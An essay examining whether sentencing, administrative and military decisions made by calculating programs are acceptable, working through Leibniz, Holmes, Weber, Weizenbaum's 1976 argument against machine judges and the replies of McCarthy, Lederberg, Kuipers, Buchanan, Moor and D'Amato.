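# Whether decisions reached by calculation alone are acceptable in courts, government and military command

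## Judgment and calculation before 1976

Long before computers existed, philosophers and lawyers argued over whether calculation could settle a dispute. Today the question concerns courts that sentence offenders, agencies that grant or refuse benefits, and military officers who decide whether to open fire. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should not make certain decisions even if they could make them correctly, a claim people still debate.

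A court convicts a man of burglary. The judge reads the file, hears the lawyers and sentences him to eighteen months. A program receives the same file and returns the same sentence. Is anything wrong with the program's sentence?

The objection can't be to the length of the sentence, since the judge chose the same length. Agreement in a single case proves little, because the judge and the program might differ if a fact were added, such as that the man stole to pay for a sick child's medicine. That is a good reason to test the program on many more cases. But if the two agreed on every case anyone thought to try, anyone who still objected would have to be objecting to something other than the result, probably the way the program reached it.

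### The terms

Calculation here means reaching a result by applying fixed or learned rules to represented inputs. A program used to sentence a burglar, for example, has only entries that stand for him, and somebody chose which facts to enter. Judgment means deciding by weighing considerations that no agreed rule ranks, such as the burglar's poverty and the householder's fear, and it requires someone who can understand the result and answer for it. This definition leaves open whether the human brain is a sort of computer. Even if it is, a defendant can still ask the judge to explain her decision and hold her to her answer.

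The "basis" of a decision can mean the process that produced it, the experience behind it, or the reasons someone offers for it. A judge who sentences on a hunch and then writes an impeccable opinion gives good reasons in writing, but her process is doubtful. A program could reproduce her opinion word for word without her twenty years of experience on the bench. An objection to the basis of a decision therefore needs to specify which of the three meanings it concerns.

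A decision is accepted if people go along with it, and acceptable if they have good reason to. A survey can measure acceptance, but showing that a decision is acceptable takes an argument. Medieval Europeans accepted trial by ordeal, though few people now think they had good reason to. People can also reject a sound procedure because it is unfamiliar.

### How a program turns a file into a sentence

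The simplest kind of program follows rules that people wrote. Invented rules for the burglary might start at eighteen months for breaking into a home, add nine for earlier convictions, and take a third off the total for a guilty plea, giving a sentence of eighteen months. Many such programs work backwards from the question, prompting the user for each fact that a rule requires, and print the chain of rules along with the answer. In the 1980s researchers wrote out the British Nationality Act as a program of this kind.

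A fitted formula has no author in that sense. Its general shape might be

months = b₀ + b₁ × (earlier convictions) + b₂ × (value stolen) + b₃ × (guilty plea),

and a fitting procedure finds the values of b that bring the formula's outputs closest to the sentences judges gave in the past, usually by making the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. Nobody decided that an earlier conviction is worth, say, four months. That number is what past sentences come to on average, with whatever wisdom or prejudice went into them. Similar formulas can forecast whether a person will offend again, and psychologists were comparing formulas with experts well before 1976.

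A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It splits the case file and the user's instructions into word fragments, turns these into numbers, and uses its learned weights to compute a probability for every fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it has produced an opinion and a prison sentence. The pick usually involves chance, so the same file can yield eighteen months on one run and twenty on another. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden 2025) lists this randomness among the drawbacks of using such models to interpret law, along with their sensitivity to the wording of the question. No line of the model's code sets out a rule about burglary, and the output reads like a judge's prose, but the process is still calculation because every step is arithmetic, by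 learned rules, on represented inputs.

These differences affect which of the older arguments apply. The complaint that rules are rigid clearly applies to the first kind of program but may not apply to the third.

### Leibniz and the accountants

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), now best known as a philosopher and mathematician, first studied law. He earned a bachelor's degree in law in 1665 and published his first thoughts on a "universal characteristic" a year later, according to the encyclopedia entry *Leibniz, Gottfried Wilhelm (1646–1716)*. The characteristic was to be a notation with fixed symbols for concepts. A second invention, the *calculus ratiocinator*, would derive new truths from old ones by applying mechanical rules to those symbols, much as arithmetic does with digits.

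Things Have History's *Leibniz's calculus ratiocinator, or let us calculate who is right* quotes the best-known statement of the hope that calculation could settle disputes, from Leibniz's *The Art of Discovery* of 1685. Leibniz wrote that once reasoning was as tangible as mathematics, people in a dispute could simply say: "Let us calculate, without further ado, to see who is right." In another passage, quoted in an older translation on the site Today in Science History, he says that every fallacy would become an error of calculation. Two philosophers who disagreed could then sit down at their counting tables like accountants, with a friend present if they liked, and work out the answer.

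Leibniz expected this to end controversies, including those between religious sects. He also expected something more modest, that people would be able to find their errors at a glance. This second benefit seems the more durable one. The loser of an argument can check a sum line by line, whoever did the adding, and so has a reason to accept the result that does not depend on trusting the winner. In the terms above, it is a claim about acceptability. (A language model does badly by this standard. Its arithmetic runs through billions of weights, and nobody finds an error in those at a glance.)

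Accountants can settle a dispute by calculation because they agree beforehand on what counts as a debit. In the burglary case, prosecution and defence will agree that eighteen and nine make twenty-seven, but they may well disagree about whether nine months is the right amount to add, or whether poverty should have had an entry. Leibniz answered that a thorough enough analysis of concepts would settle these starting points as well. No one has produced such an analysis for desert or mercy, and without it the two sides have to resolve their disagreement before they can calculate.

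### Holmes on sums and dissent

Nineteenth-century lawyers had a less ambitious version of the same hope. Formalism is the practice of deciding a case by the stated legal rule, without regard to sympathy or anything else outside it. Coan and Surden trace the formalist wish for clearer and more predictable law back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. They note that in its strongest versions, the goal was a body of law that a machine could apply without any personal or political bias.

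The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. made the classic objection in *The Common Law* (1881): "The life of the law has not been logic: it has been experience." He argued that the felt needs of a period, its moral and political theories, and even the prejudices judges share with everyone else had done more than the syllogism to settle the rules people live under. The experience he had in mind was chiefly a nation's, built up over centuries, though people often quote the line as praise for the seasoned judge. His remark is therefore less hostile to machines than it sounds, because training on the law reports gives a program at least a record of that experience, though not the experience itself.

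Holmes concluded from the history that rules outlive the reasons for them. Well into the nineteenth century, an English indictment for homicide had to state the value of the weapon, because the king could once claim the object that caused a death as forfeit. Someone applying that rule mechanically would keep recording the value indefinitely, while someone who asked what the rule was for could propose dropping it.

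Holmes sharpened the argument sixteen years later in *The Path of the Law*, where he attacked the notion that a legal system "can be worked out like mathematics from some general axioms of conduct". He granted that law, like everything else, has causes and in that broad sense develops logically, but he denied that anyone could deduce it. He observed that people blame dissenting judges as if one side had not done its sums right and a little more trouble would bring agreement. Holmes rejected this view of disagreement, which is almost exactly Leibniz's.

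He argued that a court can give any conclusion a logical form, because it can always read an unstated condition into a contract. Its choice of condition comes from some belief about what a community does or what policy is best, which the logical form does not explain, and nobody can measure such things exactly enough to draw exact conclusions from them. His example was the injured worker. Judges told juries that an employer owed nothing unless he had been negligent, but juries generally found for the worker when a case reached them. They disagreed because they favored different policies, not because either had miscalculated. The judges limited liability to harm that a prudent man would foresee, while many jurors wanted certain employers to insure the safety of the people they dealt with.

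This seems right as an answer to Leibniz but weaker as an argument against calculation in court. Holmes shows that somebody has to rank the competing goods, because no calculation can do so from nothing, but he leaves open whether a program could apply a ranking that a legislature had made. He thought it conceivable that compensation for injuries might one day follow a tariff for life and limb, as it had in early Germanic codes, and he expected the future of legal study to belong to people who knew statistics and economics. Coan and Surden describe the part of his argument that still holds as a "law of conservation of judgment", by which value judgments removed from one stage of the process reappear at another. In the burglary program, for example, whoever wrote "add nine" made the judgment that the judge would otherwise have made.

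Holmes defined law as prophecies of what the courts will do. He asked his audience to look at law as a bad man would, who cares nothing for principles and wants to know only whether he will have to pay. A formula fitted to past judgments would give the bad man the kind of prediction he wants. It would be much less useful to a judge deciding what sentence to give, because it estimates what judges have usually given. If every judge followed it, the courts would go on repeating themselves, and Holmes found it "revolting" that a rule should persist from blind imitation of the past. His theory therefore allows lawyers to use calculation to predict decisions, but offers little support for judges using it to make them.

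Holmes also told a story about a Vermont justice of the peace who heard a farmer's suit over a broken churn. The justice searched the statutes, found nothing about churns, and gave judgment for the defendant. He could not see a churn as an instance of something more general. Every lawyer simplifies by leaving out facts, such as the white hat that the client in Holmes's example wore when he made the contract, and a program's list of inputs simplifies too. Whether a decision fits the case depends on leaving out irrelevant facts like the hat and keeping relevant ones like the churn, and a list drawn up in advance will sometimes get this wrong.

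### Weber's vending machine

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) examined mechanical decision-making in government. His model of bureaucracy appeared in *Economy and Society*, which his widow published in 1921/22. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes it as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model, of a hierarchical, rule-bound and impersonal body of trained officials. Holmes was not replying to Weber, though the two often appear as opponents, because he had written decades earlier.

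Weber compared the judge in such a system to a vending machine. The pleadings and the fee go in at the top, and the judgment comes out at the bottom with reasons read mechanically from the code. This was not his ideal, and he reported that lawyers of his day resented the comparison. He suspected they resented it partly because a thoroughly bureaucratic court would come close to it.

Weber explains the appeal of such a court in the chapter "Bureaucracy" of *Economy and Society*, where he contrasts the modern office with rule by personal favour, under which a lord grants privileges to some subjects and withholds them from others. The modern agency follows general rules that an official can learn, and its power to regulate a matter does not entitle it to issue a separate command for each case. The official owes loyalty to the purpose of the office rather than to a patron, and anyone who dislikes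 a ruling can appeal to a higher office by a fixed procedure. This system offers equal treatment and predictability. Weber thought capitalism needed predictability, since a merchant can plan if he can work out beforehand what a court will do.

In Weber's sense, a court is calculable if outsiders can foresee its decisions, even if it doesn't reach them by calculation. The rule-based burglary program is calculable in this sense. A language model that chooses its words partly by chance calculates at every step, but its decisions may still be hard to foresee, so Weber's case for predictability doesn't apply to it just because it is a machine.

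In a debate in Vienna, printed as *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"* (1909), Weber warned Germans against the spread of bureaucracy, though he thought its technical superiority as plain as that of machine tools over handwork. He also saw that formal law conflicts with demands for justice in the particular case. If the rules make no allowance for a sick child, a burglar who stole to get the child medicine receives the same sentence as one who stole for fun, and the first burglar's complaint is that the rule treated them equally.

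In *The Disenchantment of Logically Formal Legal Rationality*, written for a volume planned for 2005, the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy argues that Weber never reconciled this with the rest of his thought. On Kennedy's reading, Weber needed formal legal reasoning to hold modern government together once older sources of legitimacy had gone. Yet Weber's wider theory of modernity has what Kennedy calls "irrationalist and decisionist" strands, according to which reason cannot settle the deepest choices between values and people have to make them without it. Kennedy applies this view to legal formalism itself, which Weber did not do. Weber's judge would then be making choices of the kind Holmes described while appearing to decide mechanically.

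The bureaucracy Weber compared to a machine was also made up of people. A trained official can notice that a rule has produced an absurd result and refer the case to a superior, or quietly bend the rule. An automaton would do this only if someone had programmed it to. But it also has no relatives to favour, and anyone who has dealt with a corrupt office may think that worth the loss of an official's discretion.

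### Machines for lawyers

After the Second World War, computers offered a possible way to put the idea into practice. By 1949 American legal scholars had founded a small field, jurimetrics, to bring scientific and computational methods into law, and one of its aims was a calculus of legal predictability. In 1958 the French jurist Lucien Mehl told a conference at Teddington, in England, that law could use two sorts of machine. An information machine would find the relevant precedents and scholarship, and a consultation machine would answer legal questions directly across a large field of law. Engineers had built information machines by about 1970, and by the end of the 1970s American law firms commonly used computers to search for cases. There had been little progress on consultation machines. When Weizenbaum published his book, no working machine judge existed, so anyone arguing against one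 had to start by supposing that somebody might build it.

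## Weizenbaum's argument of 1976

Joseph Weizenbaum, who taught computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against machine judges in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, describes it as a book about the immorality of applying computers to tasks that only humans ought to do.

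### ELIZA

Between 1964 and 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It followed a script, a set of rules for improvising replies on some theme. The best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out by reflecting their statements back to them. When a young woman typed "my boyfriend made me come here", the program swapped the pronouns and replied "your boyfriend made you come here".

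The magazine Computers and People (1976) reprinted the book's introduction, in which Weizenbaum described reactions to his program that had shocked him. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. The psychiatrist K. M. Colby and his colleagues imagined a computer system that could handle several hundred patients an hour, and wrote that a human therapist could be viewed as an information processor with a set of decision rules. Weizenbaum had assumed that a therapist must take part in the patient's experience of a problem and come to understand it largely through empathy. He wondered what psychiatrists who disagreed could think they were doing with their patients.

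### The argument in steps

Weizenbaum never numbered his premises. Most of what follows comes from the book and from *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a hostile review by McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence.

1. Nobody can set a limit, in principle, on how intelligent a computer might become.
2. A computer acquires its knowledge of the world through a "socialization" that necessarily differs from a human being's.
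3. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to human intelligence over some range of human affairs.
4. Judging defendants and treating psychiatric patients fall within that range, and these tasks demand wisdom.
5. People should not give a task that demands wisdom to something alien to the concerns at stake, even if it would return the correct answer.
6. So people should not let computers make judicial or psychiatric decisions.

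Because of the concession in step 1, a program that passes a law examination is not a counterexample to Weizenbaum's argument. He never denied that a program could pass one, and he wrote that it would be wrong to argue that computers can't do something purely because nobody yet knows how.

Step 2 needs more support than Weizenbaum gave it. He thought the difference between the two kinds of socialization was so obvious that even asking about it was ludicrous, and the preface to *Human-like Computers* complains that he therefore never stated it. That is a little harsh, since he did give the example of the empathic therapist. A similar example for the courts would be a judge who has been frightened and has missed her children. She knows something about eighteen months in prison that a program that outputs an eighteen-month sentence presumably doesn't. This difference is plausible, but someone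 still has to show that it affects the sentence, or that it matters even when the sentence is the same.

Weizenbaum was inconsistent about how far the alienness in step 3 extends. In the book he called a computer's intelligence "absolutely alien to any and all authentic human concerns", but in the response to McCarthy he limited the claim to "a certain range of human affairs". The wider claim seems much too wide, because health is an authentic human concern and it would be odd if no computer should ever calculate a drug dose. The narrower claim needs a boundary, which he seems to have drawn mostly by example. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture from the University of St Andrews, lists his examples as law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning.

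In another passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*, Weizenbaum writes that only people can "confront genuine human problems in human terms". This excludes every other organism, however wise, as well as computers. The argument here depends on computers not being human and no longer on their use of calculation, which is surprising in a book subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*.

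Steps 4 and 5 contain the moral claim. Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might sometimes reach a "correct" decision, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The quotation marks around "correct" are his, and may mean he doubted that a decision could be correct regardless of how someone reached it. If so, he conceded less than he appeared to.

### "Always" and "now"

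The same passage, which Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, ends with a milder conclusion. Since nobody knows how to make computers wise, Weizenbaum wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

These claims differ because "always and necessarily" covers every computer anyone will ever build, while "now" covers only the computers of 1976 and would stop applying if someone found out how to make a wise one. Someone sure of the permanent claim would not need the temporary one. Weizenbaum most likely meant the temporary claim as a minimum that even readers who rejected the rest should accept, since he introduced it as the "most elementary insight" to emerge.

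To defend the permanent claim, Weizenbaum would have to show that no computer could ever have a sufficiently human upbringing. Suppose engineers put a program in a robot body and a family raised it for eighteen years. He could answer that it would still lack human needs and a human body. This may be right, but he would also have to show that the lack spoils every judicial decision the robot makes, which is hard to establish by reasoning alone.

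The temporary claim is much easier to believe, but it has two gaps. First, Weizenbaum doesn't give a test for wisdom, so it's hard to know what evidence would end the ban. Second, many human judges are not wise either. If tasks that demand wisdom must go only to the wise, the rule disqualifies those judges too, and it doesn't help a court choose between an unwise program and an unwise magistrate. Weizenbaum would probably prefer the magistrate, but he would need a reason other than wisdom.

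### What "bases" could mean

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor complained that Weizenbaum left it unclear whether "bases" meant the computer's internal operation or the justifications it could give. Weizenbaum could also have meant the human experience the computer lacks, or the absence of anyone who chose the result. These readings support quite different conclusions.

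Weizenbaum remarked that computers can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than the most patient human being. If a judge chose a burglar's sentence by tossing a coin, the burglar would have a legitimate complaint even if the sentence happened to be right, because the coin would have landed the same way had he been innocent. A decent sentencing program, however, gives a different answer when the facts change. To object to the program because it is mechanical, Weizenbaum would have to say that arithmetic is the wrong sort of process however closely it follows the facts. Anyone who believes that the brain is also a mechanism will then ask what the right sort is. An objection to mechanism therefore either applies only to bad programs or depends on a disputed theory of the mind.

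The lack of experience fits the words "always and necessarily" better, since every computer could lack it, even when it decides correctly. But people lack experience too, in varying degrees. Weizenbaum compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture, and a judge who has always been rich is partly an outsider to a man who steals because he can't afford medicine. Few people would bar her from the case, though many would want some of her colleagues to have been poor.

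Weizenbaum objected to correct decisions as well as mistaken ones, so his argument needs the claim that a defendant has a claim to be judged by someone who knows what prison would be like for him, even if a program would pass the same sentence. A judge's experience also helps with cases nobody foresaw, which a program with a perfect record may still get wrong. This is a sensible worry about reliability, but further testing could reduce it.

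If "bases" means the reasons offered, "always" looks false by his own account. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum more or less approved of two programs, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for applied mathematics, both of which rested on explicit theories. A user who thought Mathlab's answer was wrong had either found a bug or disagreed with a mathematical theory that they could name. A defendant's lawyer can likewise read the tariff in the rule-based burglary program and attack it. This kind of challenge isn't possible with programs that nobody can follow. The St Andrews lecture gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997: you may know how it works and still not know why it made a particular move. A language model is at least as hard to follow, even if it writes a fluent opinion.

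The remaining objection is that nobody chose the sentence. If an acceptable sentence has to be somebody's choice, and computers don't choose, then no computer can pass one on its own. But if a judge reads the program's recommendation of eighteen months, agrees with it and signs the order, then apparently somebody has chosen. So this objection rules out letting a program pass sentence alone, but not letting a judge use one, provided she really chooses and doesn't just sign.

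### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum supported this last objection by distinguishing deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's short notice *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he treated deciding as a computational activity that could eventually be programmed. Choosing, in his view, came from judgment, which can consider emotions and other things that can't be expressed as numbers. He thought the capacity to choose was what makes people human.

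In the burglary case, the program decides when it adds nine months for earlier convictions, and whoever wrote that rule was choosing. Read this way, Weizenbaum's statement that computers can make judicial decisions gives away very little. (He said in the same breath that they can make psychiatric judgments, so his vocabulary was not strict.)

The distinction between deciding and choosing doesn't by itself show that courts shouldn't rely on calculation. If choice is by definition the product of judgment and never of calculation, then a calculating machine doesn't choose. But Weizenbaum also has to show that sentencing requires a fresh choice in every case. A legislature might choose once, when it sets a sentencing tariff, and leave individual sentences to calculation. The best reply on his behalf is that no tariff anticipates everything a judge ought to consider. That is persuasive for burglary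 but much less so for parking fines.

On page 44 of the book, Weizenbaum says that "judgment" is not the proper word for a decision reached by logic only, which would be "nothing more than a determined calculation" with one possible outcome. Berry quotes this line as a description of computers, but it was probably about people. *Computers can only play games*, an essay on the book's first three chapters, recounts Weizenbaum's discussion of chess, in which an appeal to the judge at a tournament should involve no judgment. The rules are complete, so the judge only has to say whether a move is legal. The phrase "their decision" in the quoted line would suit tournament officials at least as well as computers.

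If that is the setting, Weizenbaum was pointing out that people, too, calculate when the rules leave nothing open. This reading strengthens his position, because it makes the contrast between judgment and calculation depend on the task as well as on who performs it. It also makes the line poor evidence for his view of computers in general. The line doesn't describe a language model, which can produce several outcomes from the same file.

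In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, Weizenbaum (1975) wrote that a running program is detached from the real world in the same way as an abstract game such as chess, in which it makes no difference how tightly a player grips his bishop. A sentencing program works on entries that stand for a burglar, but its rules would apply in the same way if the entries stood for something else. A judge also works from a file, but she can see the defendant as well.

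### Bombing in Vietnam

Weizenbaum's military examples concern decisions that nobody seems to have made. In the 1972 article he pointed to the target selection systems used in Vietnam and the war games played on computers in the Pentagon. Teams of programmers had built such systems over many years, adding whatever technique made them work better. By the time a system came into use, most of the original programmers had left, and no person or small team still understood it. Decisions then followed criteria that nobody could state, and nobody could safely change those criteria because any substantial modification was likely to stop the whole system from working.

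Weizenbaum worried most about the effect on officials. He wrote that policy makers had handed their decisions to a technology they didn't understand while imagining they were still making policy, and that no human was any longer responsible for "what the machine says". He compared this with his father, who used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". The young Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author, work out the author's values and disagree. He thought the Pentagon's systems had no authors in this sense, so critics had nobody to disagree with.

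This is a convincing account of how officials might come to avoid responsibility by blaming a computer, but the article offers little evidence that they had. Weizenbaum named no target that a program had selected and no official who had blamed one. He did document a different kind of failure, a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons on 11 September 1971, and followed it with a warning about nuclear missiles. He also noted that a bomber pilot already operated at an enormous psychological distance from the people he burned, though this distance owed more to aircraft than to computers.

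Weizenbaum can't have meant literally that responsibility had "evaporated", because later in the article he insisted that computer scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for what they do. He called it thoroughly immoral to excuse one's work by saying that someone else would otherwise do it. Presumably he meant that officials had stopped acting as though they were responsible. Their superiors could counter that, for instance by requiring a named officer to approve each target and explain why. A bureaucracy can produce the same evasion with enough regulations. The Vietnam example is therefore a strong case against systems that nobody understands or answers for, whether or not a computer's intelligence is alien.

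A second St Andrews lecture, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarizes another story about the war from Weizenbaum's book. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing. They felt that opposing it on moral grounds was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum called this habit of turning every question into one about effective means the "imperialism of instrumental reason". He was objecting to human reasoning, which fits his preface's description of the book as "only nominally about computers".

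### The answer to McCarthy

In his response to McCarthy, dated 16 April 1976, Weizenbaum came closest to explaining why a correct result isn't enough. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a computer psychotherapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient and the surgeon. He then defended his claim in the book, which McCarthy had mocked, that an individual is dehumanized whenever someone treats him as "less than a whole person".

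Weizenbaum saw that the sentence, taken strictly, condemns almost every profession. A surgeon could not operate without some psychological distance from the patient. He allowed this distance on condition that the surgeon inwardly still saw the patient as a whole person. It was even more important to him that nobody force or encourage the patient to see himself as a mere object, and he feared that computer therapy would necessarily do this.

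Weizenbaum was writing about therapy, and his argument changes when applied to courts. A patient goes to a therapist largely to be understood, whereas a defendant may care more about a fair sentence and may be glad if the court ignores most of what there is to know about him. Weizenbaum wrote in the book that people who call justice blind mean to praise it as almost a machine, one that disregards irrelevant facts such as whether the prisoner is rich or poor. A court has to disregard such facts to treat people equally, and in that respect it treats them as less than whole.

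The condition Weizenbaum set for surgeons may also apply to judges. A judge applying a strict tariff can give a burglar the same sentence a program would have given, and still remain aware that she is sending a person to prison. On his account, the program has no inner being in which to hold that awareness. This would explain how one of two identical sentences could be less acceptable than the other, and it is probably the most promising way to fill the gap in step 5. But Weizenbaum called his remark about dehumanization "simply a statement of fact", when it is a moral claim and needs an argument. A reader who thinks a prisoner loses nothing by having an unfeeling judge will find little in the response to change that view.

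The fear about patients' self-image is different because it is a testable prediction. Weizenbaum offered no evidence for it in the response, and his stories about ELIZA don't obviously support it. The people who confided in DOCTOR treated the program as a person, and he never reported that they came to see themselves as objects.

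## The first replies, from McCarthy to Moor

By March 1976, scientists were emailing one another reviews of Weizenbaum's book. The reviewers disliked his attacks on colleagues, but they disagreed about how much of his argument was right.

### Four reviews

John McCarthy wrote the most hostile reply. In a draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his view hard to pin down. The complaint is fair where Weizenbaum wavers over how alien computers are. But McCarthy also misread him. Weizenbaum protested that McCarthy, in his review, had him saying computers could never reason as powerfully as humans, when his book set no such limit.

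The real disagreement between McCarthy and Weizenbaum was about experience. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) denied that a computer's different experience would stop it from understanding people. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind can still form a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that understanding can survive the loss of most of the usual sources of information, but not that a human life is unnecessary, because a deaf and blind person has still been a child, and has been hungry and afraid.

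McCarthy had a better answer to Weizenbaum's comparison with lobotomy. If the operation destroys essential parts of people's personalities, McCarthy replied, then it doesn't cure them. That harm is part of the result, so a proper test of results would detect it. Similarly, in court, if a machine's sentence humiliates the burglar in a way that a judge's would not, then the two eighteen-month sentences have different results. Weizenbaum needs his objection to the machine's "bases" only for cases where the machine does no such harm.

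McCarthy conceded that he knew of no program for psychotherapy that he would support, and he thought it premature to work on one until scientists understood mental processes better. He wanted to debate whether it was immoral even to try, given medicine's usual tests for efficacy and side effects. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) still set no limit on how well a program might understand people. He suggested that it might know more about them than they do, just as humans know more about dogs than dogs know about themselves, though he called this "just an opinion". The comparison also slightly supports Weizenbaum's view that a judge needs to know what it is like to be the defendant. A vet knows far more about a dog's kidneys than the dog does, perhaps without knowing what it is like to be a dog.

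The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) conceded more to Weizenbaum in *Weizenbaum book*, an email to McCarthy. He dismissed most of Weizenbaum's claims about the limits of computers as repeated statements of faith, and thought it obscurantist to say that nobody could ever understand the brain. He blamed a similar belief, that chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce, for long delays in working out the structure of DNA. But he found one "persuasive kernel" in the book, the argument that compassion and judgment draw on knowledge that requires a lifetime of being human and of having "shared love". He thought it unlikely, and undesirable, that anyone would give a machine such a life.

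Lederberg then said that anyone we trust with ethical leadership should have passed the same test. This gives Weizenbaum a reason to prefer a magistrate to a program, but it also rules out some magistrates.

Lederberg added a passage on psychotherapy to his revised version. He suggested that ELIZA's users may have found the dialogue useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. Researchers could test whether it helped them. He was sceptical but did not consider his scepticism conclusive, since a machine might help a patient towards self-knowledge much as a book can. This defence doesn't apply to courts, where the burglar has no say in how the output is interpreted.

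Benjamin Kuipers, of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tried to state Weizenbaum's good points more calmly. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) expected an "enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. He wrote that social scientists could say a good deal about how much culture a judge or psychiatrist must share with the people they deal with. He therefore agreed that a computer would make an unsuitable judge, but he regarded this as a technical judgment rather than a moral one. A technical judgment can go out of date. If a shared culture matters only because judges who lack it misread defendants, a program that misread them less often than judges do would be suitable. Weizenbaum meant his moral claim to hold even against such a program.

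Buchanan summarized the argument this way: computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever no language can describe. He doubted that anyone could apply Weizenbaum's remark about treating people as less than whole, since elections should treat voters as anonymous. He also saw that the argument, taken to its extreme, implies that the worst human decision-maker is better than the best program anyone will ever write.

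Buchanan asked instead who was using the program. In his view, a competent manager understands the basis for the program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. He added that a program is less dangerous if it can display its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. On this view, a person can inspect the basis of a decision, and whether the decision is acceptable depends partly on whether someone does so.

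In an email that September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that this review was too deep to answer without considerable thought, and that he would not have time for that. They agreed that a Stanford memo collecting the reviews should go ahead with only his reply to McCarthy.

### If judgment is computation

McCarthy's confidence points to a more general objection, which runs as follows.

1. Human judgment is something the brain does.
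2. The brain is a physical system, and a computer could in principle carry out every step of what it does.
3. So human judgment is itself a kind of computation.
4. People have good reason to accept at least some human judgments.
5. So a decision can be acceptable even though computation produced it.

Moor defended step 2, but only as a possibility. He was answering the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that every form of intelligent behaviour involves capacities that nobody can program. Dreyfus pointed out that people grasp a whole situation at once and pick out what matters. Moor agreed that we understand a pun without noticing any analysis. But he argued that behaviour that looks capricious at one level may follow laws at another, so the processes we don't notice might still be computable.

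Step 3 is a stronger claim than step 2. A computer can simulate a storm step by step, but a storm doesn't apply rules to represented inputs. The brain may apply rules in this way, or it may be like the storm, which a computer can only simulate. Someone can therefore believe that the brain is wholly physical and still deny that judgment is calculation.

Even if the objection succeeds, it shows only that nobody can reject the program's eighteen-month sentence merely because a mechanism produced it. Weizenbaum based a computer's alienness on its history. Even if a judge's brain is a computer, the judge grew up among people and has been afraid. The sentencing program has had no such life, so Weizenbaum's complaint survives, as does the complaint that nobody is accountable for the program's sentence.

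The objection is stronger against the phrase "always and necessarily". If judgment is computation, a program could in principle have everything a good judge has, including the inner awareness that Weizenbaum wanted surgeons to keep. The objection does not affect his milder claim about what people ought to do *now*.

Weizenbaum also feared that people who thought of one another as machines would treat one another badly. Lederberg answered that the most savage tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, firmly believed in a special life force and merely thought that one people had more of it. Kuipers was more worried, and urged his colleagues not to encourage the belief that a human being is "only a machine". Lederberg's examples show that people can be cruel without a mechanical view of one another, but such a view could still make cruelty easier.

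### D'Amato's machine

In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, Anthony D'Amato (1977), a law professor at Northwestern University, supposed that someone had built a machine judge. He began by stipulating that the law settles every case, even the hardest, and that the computer has no discretion, so it always returns the same decision on the same facts.

A jury would still establish those facts. An operator would type them in, and the computer would return a number, positive if the plaintiff wins and negative if the defendant does. A score near 1 would mean that the law almost entirely favors the plaintiff, and a score near 0 would mean that the precedents conflict.

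To build the machine, lawyers would read the reported cases, enter perhaps fifty relevant facts from each, and record who won. They would have to leave out irrelevant facts, such as the length of a person's name, in case the computer found a correlation with winning. A regression, the same sort of procedure that produced the sentencing formula for burglary, would then find weights for the facts. D'Amato's main example was choice of law, the question of which state's law governs when, say, two residents of one state have an accident in another. For these cases, the recorded outcome would be which state's law applied instead of who won. With invented weights, the program might add 0.5 because both parties live in the court's own state, subtract 0.6 because the accident happened elsewhere, and add 0.2 because it happened in an aircraft that was merely passing over. The total is 0.1, so the court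 applies its own state's law. The same accident in a car scores −0.1, so the other state's law applies. The computer would calculate the weight for aircraft from the earlier decisions, so nobody would have to specify that aircraft matter.

D'Amato expected mostly practical gains. Parties with weak cases argue at length over procedure to wear the other side down, and he thought ordinary people would rather have such questions settled cheaply and promptly than correctly. Lawyers could type in the facts they hoped to prove and learn beforehand whether to go on. The computer would also ignore a litigant's race, wealth and manners, whereas a judge may unknowingly favour people who defer to her.

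He listed four losses. Precedent would stop developing, because new decisions would only reflect the old ones. Some branches of law would become dull to teach and practise, though this didn't trouble him much. Litigants might feel dehumanized if a computer decided the merits of their cases. Finally, he conceded that Weizenbaum might be right about empathy, and that a computer without it could reach bizarre results in substantive law. He thought criminal cases were the worst place to start, partly because American juries have sometimes acquitted people in defiance of the law, and a computer that must follow the law could never do that.

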